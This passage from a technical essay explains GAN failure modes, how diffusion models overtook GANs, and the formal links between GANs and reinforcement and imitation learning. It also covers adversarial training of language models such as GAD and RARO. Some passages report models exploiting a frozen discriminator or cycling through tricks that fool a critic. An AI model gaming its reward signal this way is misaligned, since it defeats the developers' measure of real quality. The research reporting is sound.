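The example of cats and dogs shows how this can happen. If the discriminator stayed fixed, the generator could lower its loss most by producing only dogs. If it did so before the discriminator caught up, the best new discriminator would rate cats at 1 and dogs at 0.33, and the generator's best response would be to produce only cats. The tutorial explains collapse by the order in which the two networks are optimized. In the formula, the generator has to do well against a discriminator that adapts to it, which rewards matching the whole distribution. With the order reversed,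 the generator only has to do well against the current discriminator, so it can keep producing the one sample that looks most real. Gradient descent updates both networks together and often behaves like the reversed version.

GANs that minimise other measures of the difference between distributions also settle on only a few kinds of output, so the tutorial attributes the problem to the training procedure rather than the objective. One remedy lets the discriminator compare each sample with others in the same batch, so that it can detect when generated samples are too alike.

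A collapsed generator can look much better than it is, because each of its pictures may be flawless. A GAN trained on street scenes could produce thousands of convincing streets but never one with a child running into the road. Such gaps show up more directly in a language model's training loss, which becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data. Under the GAN formula, a generator that never produced a dog would only raise the value from −1.39 to −0.95. In practice, nobody can calculate even this value, because nobody can calculate q for a real generator.

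### Cycling

Ordinary training reduces a single error, but training a GAN requires finding a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither network can improve its own result while the other stays the same. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) points out that gradient descent is designed to reduce an error, not to find a Nash equilibrium.

The tutorial illustrates the difficulty with a tiny game. One player controls x and tries to minimise the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0. The slope of xy is y with respect to x and x with respect to y, so each step changes x by −y times the step size and y by +x times the step size. From x = 1 and y = 0, with a step size of 0.1, the players move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). With infinitely small steps they would circle the equilibrium forever, but with real steps they spiral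 outwards. Here the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 1.64 times as far away as when they started.

GANs often behave similarly on a larger scale, moving from one kind of sample to another without settling. The tutorial describes an experiment in which the data formed several separate clusters. The generator produced points from one cluster at a time and switched to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one. What such a generator can produce depends on when its developers stop training, and it may no longer produce samples it could produce earlier. Collapse and cycling are both serious problems for a method meant to supply a general model of the world, because an intelligent system has to cope with rare cases as well as typical ones.

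### The case for GANs as an ingredient of general intelligence

The tutorial contains most of the points needed to argue that GANs could be part of general intelligence, though it doesn't claim that they lead to it. GANs learn from unlabelled data, learn their objective instead of relying on a formula that a person wrote, and can produce output that looks creative.

Pictures are usually much easier to collect than to label. Developers could use a GAN to train a classifier on unlabelled pictures by adding an extra category for "generated". The classifier then learned to assign unlabelled pictures to one of the real categories, without a label to specify which. By 2016 this method gave the best results on several small image datasets with between 20 and 8,000 labels, where developers typically used 50,000 or more.

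The learned objective helps when a question has many right answers. Suppose a network has to predict the next frame of a video of a turning head, and the head could turn slightly more or less. If the network minimises squared error, its best prediction is the average of the possible frames. In the tutorial's example, this averaging blurred the eyes and made the ears almost disappear. A discriminator classifies this average as fake because no real frame looks like it, and adding an adversarial loss produced a sharp head in one plausible position.

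As for creativity, one program turned a few green lines drawn by a user into a grassy field. It also turned a black triangle into a detailed mountain. Another GAN seemed to have learned separate concepts that could be combined. When researchers took its internal code for a man with glasses, subtracted the code for a man without glasses and added the code for a woman without glasses, the generator produced a woman with glasses.

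These strengths are real, but they support less than they seem to. Language models also learn from unlabelled data, without an opponent. A GAN's learned objective rewards only resemblance to the training examples. AlphaZero could surpass human players because its reward came from winning, whereas a discriminator trained on human games would penalize a move better than any a human had played. The same limit applies to creativity, because an ideal generator exactly reproduces the distribution of its training data. A discriminator can accept an image of a mountain that nobody has photographed, but one trained on old styles of painting would classify a new style as fake.

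### What a trained GAN lacks

A trained generator has no goal, since nothing in it makes one picture preferable to another. It also doesn't act over time. Each sample is a complete episode, which the discriminator scores regardless of what the generator produced before or will produce next.

A GAN also provides no general way to answer questions about what it has modelled. A person who has seen many streets can say how unusual a particular street is, or guess what lies behind a parked van. A GAN can't be used to judge how unusual a street is, because it gives no explicit probability for a picture. The discriminator doesn't help, because at equilibrium it outputs 1/2 for every picture. Guessing what lies behind the van would require finding the random input that produces the visible part of the street, which the basic method can't do. Researchers have trained additional networks to recover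 the input, with partial success in the early versions.

GANs were also hard to apply to language. The generator learns from a slope, so its output has to be something it can change by a tiny amount. It can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make the word "cat" slightly more like "dog". The tutorial suggested using the policy-gradient method REINFORCE, or generating numbers that a program would then convert into words. Predicting the next token avoids the problem because the network outputs probabilities, which change smoothly.

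A GAN could still be part of a larger system. The tutorial suggests that an agent could use a generative model to predict the results of its actions, or practise in an imagined environment where mistakes do no damage. But the goals and decisions would have to come from the rest of the agent, and any good generative model could fill the same role.

### How diffusion models overtook GANs

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that diffusion models could produce pictures of about the same quality as ProgressiveGAN, a well-known GAN, on a collection of scenes at 256 by 256 pixels. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) showed that they could surpass the best GANs on several datasets.

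Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower is better. An image-recognition network converts real and generated pictures into lists of features, and FID compares the averages and spread of the two sets. With only one feature, FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A generator with the right average but half the standard deviation of the real data would still score badly, so FID is sensitive to lost variety. Recall measures variety more directly, as the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones.

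On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, Dhariwal and Nichol's best single diffusion model reached an FID of 4.59, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN. The diffusion model's recall was 0.52, compared with 0.28 for BigGAN-deep. Individual pictures looked about equally good, but the diffusion model's samples included things missing from the GAN's, such as single flamingos, close-ups of ostrich heads, and a tench without a person holding it.

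Diffusion models have a fixed target, so they don't depend on keeping two networks in balance, which made them easier to scale. But without further help, the same diffusion model had an FID of 10.94, worse than BigGAN-deep. Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that GANs had an advantage because they could trade variety for quality. They gave diffusion models the same option by adding a classifier that steers each picture towards its category. This lowered recall from 0.63 to 0.52 and improved FID to 4.59. Steering ten times as strongly lowered recall to 0.32 and worsened FID to 9.11.

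The remaining advantage of GANs was speed. The diffusion model ran its network 250 times for each picture, while a GAN runs its generator once. With 25 runs the diffusion model reached a score of 5.44, but it was still much slower than a GAN.

### A simpler GAN

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) argues that GANs got their reputation for being hard to train from poor objectives and outdated networks. It presents a system called R3GAN, and one of R3GAN's two changes to the objective is to compare each generated picture with a real one. The usual discriminator scores every picture separately, so a single boundary can divide real pictures from generated ones, and the generator can lower its loss by moving all its samples just across that boundary. Comparing the pictures in pairs keeps a boundary near every real picture and penalizes the generator for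 ignoring some of them.

It also penalises the discriminator for steep slopes, on both real and generated pictures. If the discriminator's output still sloped when the generator matched the data, it would push the generator away again. In the game of x and y, the equivalent is a penalty of y²/2 on the second player. Each step then moves y by 0.1 × (x − y) instead of 0.1 × x, and the players spiral towards the equilibrium instead of away from it.

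Huang and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 1,000 combinations of handwritten digits by counting how many the generator produced. A small network produced 693 with the usual objective and both penalties, and all 1,000 with the paired objective. They also prove that training converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium, but this guarantee is weak in practice. The proof holds with a penalty on real pictures alone, yet training with only that penalty quickly diverged in the experiment.

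On photographs of faces, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the GAN it was meant to simplify. Most of the improvement came from the network design. In shorter test runs, removing StyleGAN2's special techniques raised FID from 7.52 to 12.46, the new objective lowered it to 11.65, and a modern network design lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues credit the objective's stability with making the new design possible, so the objective may still have been essential. On ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, one run of the generator gave an FID of 2.09, slightly better than the 2.23 of a diffusion model that needed 79 runs. Recall was 0.59, a little below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models. They had not tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating pictures from text.

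Later work has shown that GANs can also compete on larger pictures. Many GANs produce a picture in stages of increasing resolution, and the discriminator checks each stage separately. In *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) found that the stages often don't depict the same thing, so later ones largely repaint the picture instead of refining it. Their system, CAT, adds a penalty for the difference between each early stage's picture and the final one. It reached an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels in a single run.

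Two other 2026 systems have scored better on the same benchmark. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) presents W-Flow, a one-step method with a different mathematical basis, which scored 1.29. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) describes FiST, which starts with a slow model that removes noise in many steps and trains a faster model to do the same work in a few. It then refines the faster model against a discriminator.

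| System | Method | Network runs per picture | FID on ImageNet, 256 × 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 1 | 6.95 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol's model | diffusion | 250 | 4.59 |
| CAT | GAN | 1 | 1.56 |
| W-Flow | gradient flow | 1 | 1.29 |
| Best diffusion model in Hyun and colleagues' comparison | diffusion | 500 | 1.13 |
| FiST | many-step model shortened, then adversarial refinement | a few | 1.11 |

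Small gaps in this table mean little, because details of the calculation affect FID and FiST's figure comes from whichever saved version of the model had the lowest FID. But CAT's score is far better than that of the diffusion model that overtook GANs in 2021, so a fixed limit on what adversarial training can achieve does not explain why diffusion models took the lead.

### Making diffusion models faster

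Most recent adversarial training of large image and video models follows the pattern of FiST. Developers first train a diffusion model, which learns what images or videos look like but takes many steps to generate one. They then use a discriminator to reduce the number of steps.

Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, use an adversarial loss alone to turn a text-to-image diffusion model into a one-step generator. They copy the diffusion model's weights into the generator and train it against a discriminator on 500,000 real pictures. With SDXL, a widely used open model, FID improved from 19.29 for the original to 11.03 for the one-step version. With SD3.5-M, it improved from 18.01 to 13.73, with one run of the network instead of 40. The seven other one-step versions of SDXL in their comparison all combined an adversarial loss with other methods.

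The one-step version of SD3.5-M had a better FID than the original model, but it scored slightly lower on all three measures that predict which pictures people prefer. Training was also still unstable, and it collapsed with one discriminator design. With another, quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly declined, because the generator and discriminator had adapted too closely to each other. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly changing how the discriminator combined image features every 5,000 steps, which lowered the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. Using a larger network to supply those features made the results worse, which they attribute to the balance between the generator and discriminator.

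Speed matters even more for video. *One-Forcing* (2026) traces how adversarial training moved from early video GANs to methods that generate a clip in one step, or produce one compressed frame at a time for live streaming. *SeedVR2* (2025) uses adversarial training to restore low-quality video in a single step, and *Taming Diffusion Transformer for Efficient Mobile Video Generation in Seconds* (2025) uses it to cut generation to about four steps on mobile devices. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), which presents a family of image and video models, shortens its fast video versions to 16 runs of the network, then uses adversarial training to restore the visual quality lost. It reports that adding noise to the discriminator's input images made training more stable.

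*AAD-1* (2026) reports that earlier one-step methods for generating video in sequence suffered from "motion collapse", in which movement is lost. A discriminator that checks frames separately can miss this, since every frame of a frozen video may look real. AAD-1's discriminator therefore scores the whole video, and a warm-up stage without adversarial training makes early training more stable.

In these systems, the knowledge of what a street or a face looks like comes mainly from the diffusion model, and the adversarial stage speeds up generation. Developers may not need a discriminator even for the speedup. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) turned a 50-step diffusion-type model into a one-step generator without any adversarial loss, by training it directly on a distance of the same kind as FID. The best results looked as good as the original model's or better.

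## The mathematical links between GANs and reinforcement learning

The generator in a GAN produces an output, receives a score and changes its weights to score higher, much like an RL agent whose reward comes from another network. Researchers have made this resemblance precise in several ways, some stronger than others. If the generator's probabilities can be calculated, training a GAN is the same algorithm as a certain form of inverse RL. In other links, a GAN is a special case of a broader method, though sometimes only after that method is changed. The resemblance to self-play is just an analogy. The links between GANs and RL have become more important in practice since 2025, because researchers now use them to train language models on tasks that a program can't grade.

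### A GAN as an actor and a critic

Pfau and Vinyals describe a decision problem in which an actor-critic method behaves like a GAN. The actor sets every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly shows either this image or a real one, and the reward is 1 if the image shown is real and 0 if it isn't. The critic receives the image shown and predicts the reward. Since the reward is 1 only for real images, this prediction estimates the probability that the image is real, which is what a GAN's discriminator calculates.

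An exact match requires four changes to the usual actor-critic method:

1. The actor has to be blind. If it could see the real image, it could simply copy it.
2. The critic needs the discriminator's loss from a GAN instead of the squared error that is usual for value functions.
3. The actor normally follows the slope of the critic's value estimate. A generator follows the slope of the loss, so the actor's gradient needs an extra scaling factor.
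4. The actor must not learn from rounds in which the environment shows a real image.

A GAN is therefore a special case of a modified actor-critic method. The problem also lasts only one step, because an image doesn't affect what happens next.

Oddly, the actor in this problem can't influence the reward. A coin toss decides whether the image shown is real, so every policy has a value of 0.5 and the true policy gradient is zero. The policy-gradient identity gives the same result, because when the reward doesn't depend on the action, the gradient is the average reward times the average slope of the log-probabilities, and that average slope is always zero.

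The actor learns anyway because the critic can't distinguish correlation from cause. In the earlier example, where half of the real pictures but only 10% of the generated ones show dogs, a dog picture is real 83% of the time and a cat picture 36%. The critic learns these percentages, and the actor follows the critic's slope and generates more dogs. The reward doesn't increase, because the coin toss stays the same, but a dog becomes weaker evidence of a real picture, so the critic lowers its rating of dogs. Once 50% of the actor's pictures show dogs, both ratings are 0.5 and the actor has no slope to follow.

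In ordinary RL, a better critic helps the actor collect more reward. In a GAN, every change to the generator based on the critic's feedback makes the critic's predictions less accurate, so the two networks are opponents. The generator also has to keep its output random to match the data, whereas an RL agent that sees the whole state can always do as well by choosing a fixed action for each state.

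Pfau and Vinyals compared the techniques that each field had used by 2016 to keep training stable.

| Technique | What it does | Used in GANs | Used in actor-critic methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | pauses one network when it gets too far ahead | yes | yes |
| Batch normalisation | rescales values inside the network, using the average and spread of a batch | yes | yes |
| Label smoothing | replaces targets of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme ones | yes | no |
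| Historical averaging | penalises weights that move far from their past average | yes | no |
| Minibatch discrimination | lets the discriminator compare samples in a batch | yes | no |
| Replay buffer | trains the critic on older samples as well as new ones | no | yes |
| Entropy bonus | rewards the actor for varied behaviour | no | yes |
| Target network | calculates the critic's targets from older weights | not applicable | yes |

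Some of these techniques address the same problem under different names. An actor that explores too little resembles a generator that has collapsed onto a few kinds of picture, so Pfau and Vinyals expected methods that encourage exploration to also make generated samples more varied. Target networks have no use in a GAN because the problem ends after one step, so the target contains no estimate of future reward.

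Pfau and Vinyals tried a replay buffer in a GAN but could not get correct samples even for simple distributions, probably because old samples bias the discriminator. Suppose the generator has reached the correct 50% dogs and 50% cats, but half of the fake pictures used to train the discriminator date from when the generator produced only 10% dogs. The fakes then contain 30% dogs. The best discriminator gives a dog picture a 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63 probability of being real and a cat picture 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7) = 0.42, which pushes the generator to produce more than 50% dogs.

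### A discriminator that learns a cost

Inverse RL starts from an expert's behaviour and infers the cost that the behaviour keeps low. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) Many costs fit the same behaviour, and real experts are not perfectly consistent. Maximum-entropy inverse RL deals with this by assuming that costly behaviour is less likely but still possible:

$$p(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-c(\tau)}$$

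Here τ is a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions), c(τ) is its cost, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a driver takes the motorway on 80% of trips and the back road on 20%, the back road is a quarter as likely, so its cost is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. A policy that only minimised cost would always take the motorway. To reproduce the driver's habits, the policy has to minimise its average cost minus its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are.

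Z is difficult to compute because it is a sum over every possible trajectory. Guided cost learning estimates it from trajectories sampled from a policy, and corrects for how likely the policy was to produce each one. It alternates between improving the cost and improving the policy.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is a GAN with a particular discriminator. The best discriminator, as before, is p/(p + q), where p and q are a sample's probabilities in the data and under the generator. An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole fraction. If q is known, one can put it into the formula and write p in terms of a cost:

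$$D(\tau)=\frac{e^{-c(\tau)}/Z}{e^{-c(\tau)}/Z+q(\tau)}$$

The network now has to learn only c and Z. Finn and colleagues prove that the Z that minimizes the discriminator's loss is the estimate that guided cost learning computes. With that Z, the discriminator's loss and the inverse RL objective have the same gradient with respect to the cost network's weights, so gradient descent takes the same steps in both.

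The generator's side matches too. Its loss in this version combines the two generator losses from the previous section. For each sample, the combined loss is log(1 − D) − log D, and substituting the formula for D gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log(1-D)-\log D]=\mathbb{E}_{q}[c(\tau)]+\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log q(\tau)]+\log Z$$

The first term on the right is the average cost, the second is the negative entropy of the policy, and log Z is constant while the generator trains. The generator therefore minimises average cost minus entropy, as the policy does in inverse RL.

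In the example of cats and dogs, the data are split 50/50, so a trained discriminator gives both animals the same cost. With Z set to 1, that cost is log 2, or 0.693. A generator that produces 90% cats and 10% dogs has an entropy of 0.325, so its loss is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, or about 0.37. This is also the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the generator's distribution:

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

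Because the cost function assigns the same value to cats and dogs, the generator can lower its loss only by raising its entropy. Entropy reaches its maximum of 0.693 when the generator produces half cats and half dogs, and the loss is then zero.

This link is an identity, but it holds only if one can calculate q. That is impractical for an ordinary image GAN but easy for a language model, where the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. When q can be calculated, one could also skip the discriminator and train the model directly to give the data a high probability, as in pretraining. Finn and colleagues argue that the adversarial version can still be better when the model is too simple to represent all the data.

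Suppose an expert goes left around a tree half the time and right the other half, and a policy can only steer in one direction with a little random variation. Direct training makes the policy cover both routes, so it aims between them and hits the tree. The adversarial loss strongly penalises trajectories that the expert never takes, so the policy settles on one side. This reduces variety, which the adversarial loss penalises only lightly. A generator that produced only cats would have an adversarial loss of just 0.69.

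The learned cost also gives the discriminator a fixed goal, because the part that the network has to learn depends only on the data. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator's correct output changes whenever the generator does. Finn and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a fixed goal could make training much more stable.

### Imitation without recovering the cost

Many people who use inverse RL want only the expert's behaviour, not the cost function. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) therefore looked for a way to learn the policy directly. Their theory uses the occupancy measure, which records how often an agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. They prove that inferring a cost function and then running RL on it amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. If the cost function is unrestricted,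 the two measures match exactly.

Matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly is not useful in practice, because a few recordings leave out most situations and a policy that matched them exactly could never enter those situations. Ho and Ermon instead apply a smooth penalty to differences between the agent's and the expert's occupancy measures. One of the many penalties their framework allows leads to the objective of a GAN, with a discriminator that measures how far the agent is from the expert. The resulting method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), is thus a special case of inverse RL followed by RL.

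In the procedure that *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes, the agent first acts in its environment, and the discriminator learns to tell the agent's states and actions from the expert's. An RL step then uses the logarithm of the discriminator's output, here the probability that the behaviour is the agent's, as its cost. RL is necessary because the agent does not know how to differentiate the environment, so the gradient can't pass through it.

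The earlier example of a car that drifts out of its lane shows what this adds to copying actions. Suppose the expert spends 2% of the time near the edge and the agent 20%. If nothing else distinguishes them, the best discriminator assigns a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02) = 0.91 that a position near the edge is the agent's, and 0.8/(0.8 + 0.98) = 0.45 that a position near the centre is. RL minimises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over time. The logarithm is lower near the centre (log 0.45 = −0.80) than near the edge (log 0.91 = −0.10), so the agent learns to steer back after a drift even though no recording shows how.

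Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on realistic physics simulations of bodies with many joints, using various amounts of expert data, and report that it beat competing methods by a wide margin. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) counts it among the most influential methods in the field and rates it as more sample-efficient than copying actions by supervised learning, meaning that it needs fewer demonstrations. The agent still has to practise in its environment, which is much easier in a simulator than on a real robot.

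Finn and colleagues point out that GAIL, unlike their own result, uses an ordinary discriminator that doesn't include the policy's probabilities, so the expert's cost function can't be recovered from it. After training, developers keep only the policy. This is enough to repeat a task in the same setting, but a recovered cost function might also have explained the expert's goal or helped to train an agent with a different body.

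### Artificial curiosity and a dispute over priority

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a pair of competing networks in 1990 to help RL agents explore. In this method, called artificial curiosity, one network chooses actions and a second network, a world model, predicts their effects. The first network is rewarded for the second's prediction errors, so it learns to seek out situations that the world model predicts poorly. As the world model improves, those situations stop producing reward and the agent moves on to new ones.

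In the simplest version, an agent rewarded for prediction errors could get stuck in front of a television that shows random noise, because the noise is always unpredictable. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvements in the predictions instead. Noise never becomes more predictable, so watching it brings no reward.

In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, Schmidhuber (2020) claims that a GAN is a simplified version of the 1990 artificial curiosity system, which has two networks. In the simplified version, each trial lasts one step, and the first network's only input is random numbers. It produces an image, which the system replaces with a real one in a fixed share of trials. The environment returns 1 if the image belongs to the training set and 0 if it doesn't. The second network, acting as the discriminator, predicts this answer, and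 the first, acting as the generator, is trained to make the prediction wrong.

The mathematics mostly supports the claim. One small difference is that a GAN labels each image by where it came from, whereas Schmidhuber's environment checks whether the image is in the training set. For photographs the two labels nearly always match, because a generator hardly ever reproduces a training photograph exactly. They differ if the only possible outputs are "cat" and "dog". Both are in the training set, so the environment always returns 1, and the generator gets no signal if it produces too few dogs. The correspondence holds for the original GAN objective but not for the altered generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues used in practice.

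In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues discussed another of Schmidhuber's methods, predictability minimisation, in which one network learns features of the data that a second network can't predict from each other. They argued that it differed from a GAN partly because it minimised a single objective and was not a minimax game, in which one player maximises what the other minimises. Schmidhuber rejects that description. Their argument doesn't address the claim about curiosity, which concerns a different method.

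Schmidhuber has a good claim to priority on the general idea of two networks with opposed objectives, but a special case can still be a new invention. Artificial curiosity used the game for exploration. To use it to reproduce a distribution of images, someone had to choose that environment, prove that the equilibrium matches the data, and show that the method works. This dispute over credit has little bearing on what GANs can do.

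Curiosity is arguably more relevant to general intelligence than GANs, which are a special case of it. A curious agent chooses its own experiments over many steps, while a GAN's generator makes one image at a time for a fixed test.

Self-play and GANs both involve competition, but they differ in their methods and in how they are scored. Schmidhuber separates GANs from a line of game-playing programs that dates back to 1959, because those early programs did not use unsupervised neural networks, gradient descent or a model of data. A more important difference is that the rules of the game determine the score in self-play, while the score in a GAN depends on resemblance to the training data.

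Like GAN training, self-play can get stuck in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses the best reply to the opponent's last move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving.

### Training language models without an automatic check

RL works well on mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers. A program can't check an essay or a poem in the same way, but people and stronger models have written plenty of good examples. A discriminator that compares a model's answers with those examples could supply the reward. The policy gradient removes the old obstacle to using GANs for text because it doesn't require the reward to be differentiable.

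*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" whose developer releases its text but not its probabilities. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which answered about 200,000 prompts. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for a score, and learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The student's reward is the score of its own answer. The paper calls this method generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

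The student in their largest experiment had 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored its answers to ordinary chat prompts, and the average was 50.0 before training, 50.6 after supervised training on the teacher's answers, and 52.1 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. The gains look modest on this scale, but human raters also preferred the GAD answers more than half of the time in almost all comparisons, and rated them worse less than 30% of the time. The small lead over the teacher is weak evidence that the student surpassed it, because Chi and colleagues chose among saved versions of each model partly by GPT-4o's scores.

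The supervised student shared more short phrases with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet it scored lower. In a toy experiment with a student too simple to match every kind of teacher output, GAD training concentrated the student's probability on the kinds it could match, while supervised training spread it over all of them. This agrees with Finn and colleagues' argument about policies that cannot represent all the data.

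Another experiment tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. With a frozen discriminator, the student began to exploit its flaws after about 300 training steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When both networks kept training, this didn't happen over thousands of steps. Giving either network a head start also does harm. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 when both networks had been trained beforehand, but 49.0 when only the student had been trained on the teacher's answers, slightly below the 49.2 from supervised training.

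#### Learning to reason from answers alone

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) addresses the harder problem of learning from expert answers that seldom include the reasoning behind them. A model could reach the same answer through an enormous number of lines of reasoning, and direct training would require adding up the probabilities of them all, which is impossible in practice. The paper's method, RARO, uses inverse RL instead. It learns a reward for which the best policy would produce the expert's answers, and it derives that policy from nearly the same exponential formula as maximum-entropy inverse RL.

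In RARO, one language model serves as both the policy and the critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it receives this answer and the expert's, both unlabeled, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic's reward was 1 for the right choice, 0 for the wrong one and 0.55 for a tie. The policy's reward was 1 if the critic picked the policy's answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

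With these rewards, a critic that is less than 55% sure does better to declare a tie. If the answers are equally good, guessing earns each side 0.5 on average, while a tie earns the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6. The two sides' interests are therefore no longer completely opposed, and the game has a stable outcome when the policy matches the expert. In one experiment, the critic settled on declaring a tie about 70% of the time.

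Cai and colleagues tested RARO on two tasks with answers that a program can check, Countdown and DeepMath, and on poetry, which has no such check. RARO did not use the results of the checks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of varied mathematics problems. For poetry, GPT-5 judged whether a model's poem was better than the human poem on the same theme.

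| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised training on expert answers | RARO | RL with an automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion (wins against human poem) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | no check exists |

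RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that an automatic check made possible on Countdown, and about 60% on DeepMath with the larger model. This gap may be because a critic can verify a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic, but may have to solve a DeepMath problem itself to tell which answer is right. RARO still outperformed supervised training by a large margin on both. The poetry result is less certain because it relies on another model's subjective judgments, and the human poem still won three times out of four.

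The Countdown model also learned to try combinations and try again when a result was too high, although its training examples contained only finished answers. It solved 33.1% of the problems when limited to 256 tokens of reasoning and 61.3% when limited to 4,096. A model trained with supervised learning solved 40.7% at every limit.

Unlike the discriminator in GAIL, the critic remains useful after training, when it can choose among several answers to the same question through a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per question, this raised the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%.

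#### Old problems in a new setting

RARO needed a replay buffer, the technique that had failed for Pfau and Vinyals. Without it, the policy cycled through a few tricks that fooled the critic, because the critic lost the ability to detect each one while it was learning to resist another. The critic's reward began to oscillate strongly after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic labelled every comparison a tie. Accuracy for the smallest model on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Cai and colleagues solved this by drawing half of the critic's comparisons from a store of all past answers, but on poetry the rewards still oscillated with the buffer.

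Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, made a similar change to GAD. They drew half of the discriminator's comparisons from a pool of 4,096 recent ones, while the student still learned only from its new answers. With students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD. Scores improved in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though these are not independent tests because they share prompts and trained models. In one run, the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance on new answers fell from six to one.

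The buffer can bias the reward. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal reward for an answer is the logarithm of a ratio, in which the answer's probability under the teacher is divided by its probability among the student answers that the discriminator trains on. If those answers all come from the current student, maximising this reward lowers the same KL divergence as in the example of cats and dogs. Older answers change the denominator and so bias the reward, just as old pictures made the discriminator favour dogs too strongly. Ma and colleagues show that the buffer helps if it removes more random error than it adds in bias, but they assume this condition and do not prove it. A buffer that covers only about 16 training steps probably keeps the bias small.

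Combining a discriminator with RL also creates its own problem. GRPO, the RL algorithm in these systems, samples several answers to each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss used to train GAD's discriminator does not favor preserving those differences. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers average 0. The discriminator's loss is 0.13 if both student answers score 0, but 0.18 if one scores −1 and the other 1. For a given average, the loss is always lowest when every student answer gets the same score, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from.

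In a real GAD run, about 8.5% of the groups of answers had a spread of scores less than 15% of the overall spread, and this share did not fall as training went on. Small errors in the discriminator can reverse the ranking of answers in such groups. Cui and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the scores in each group apart, which reduced the share to below 2%.

### What the equivalences imply for general intelligence

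A proof that two methods are equivalent lets researchers reuse techniques and anticipate failures. Replay buffers, which came from RL, helped adversarial training of language models, but only after researchers found settings in which the benefits outweighed the harms. Cycling, a known failure of GANs, occurred again when the networks generated text instead of images.

The equivalence between GANs and inverse RL does not add an ability that neither method had. If a GAN whose generator's probabilities are known is the same algorithm as maximum-entropy inverse RL, then counting both as ingredients of general intelligence counts the same ingredient twice. The two methods also share a limit, because both are trained to reproduce the behaviour in their data and neither objective rewards improving on it.

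RARO does not seem to be a counterexample. Its model learned to search for solutions from examples that showed only answers, but RL with an automatic check solved slightly more of the same Countdown problems without any expert answers. The search therefore seems to come from letting a pretrained model practise with a reward. The discriminator supplies that reward where no check exists, which is valuable because most of what people do has no automatic check. So far the evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the method still needs examples from someone who can already do the task.

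## How language models combine deep learning and reinforcement learning

Developers train today's language models in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the same network on examples of good answers and train it further with RL, where the reward comes from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check. Researchers disagree about how much RL adds to what the network has already learned from text.

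### One network, two sources of text

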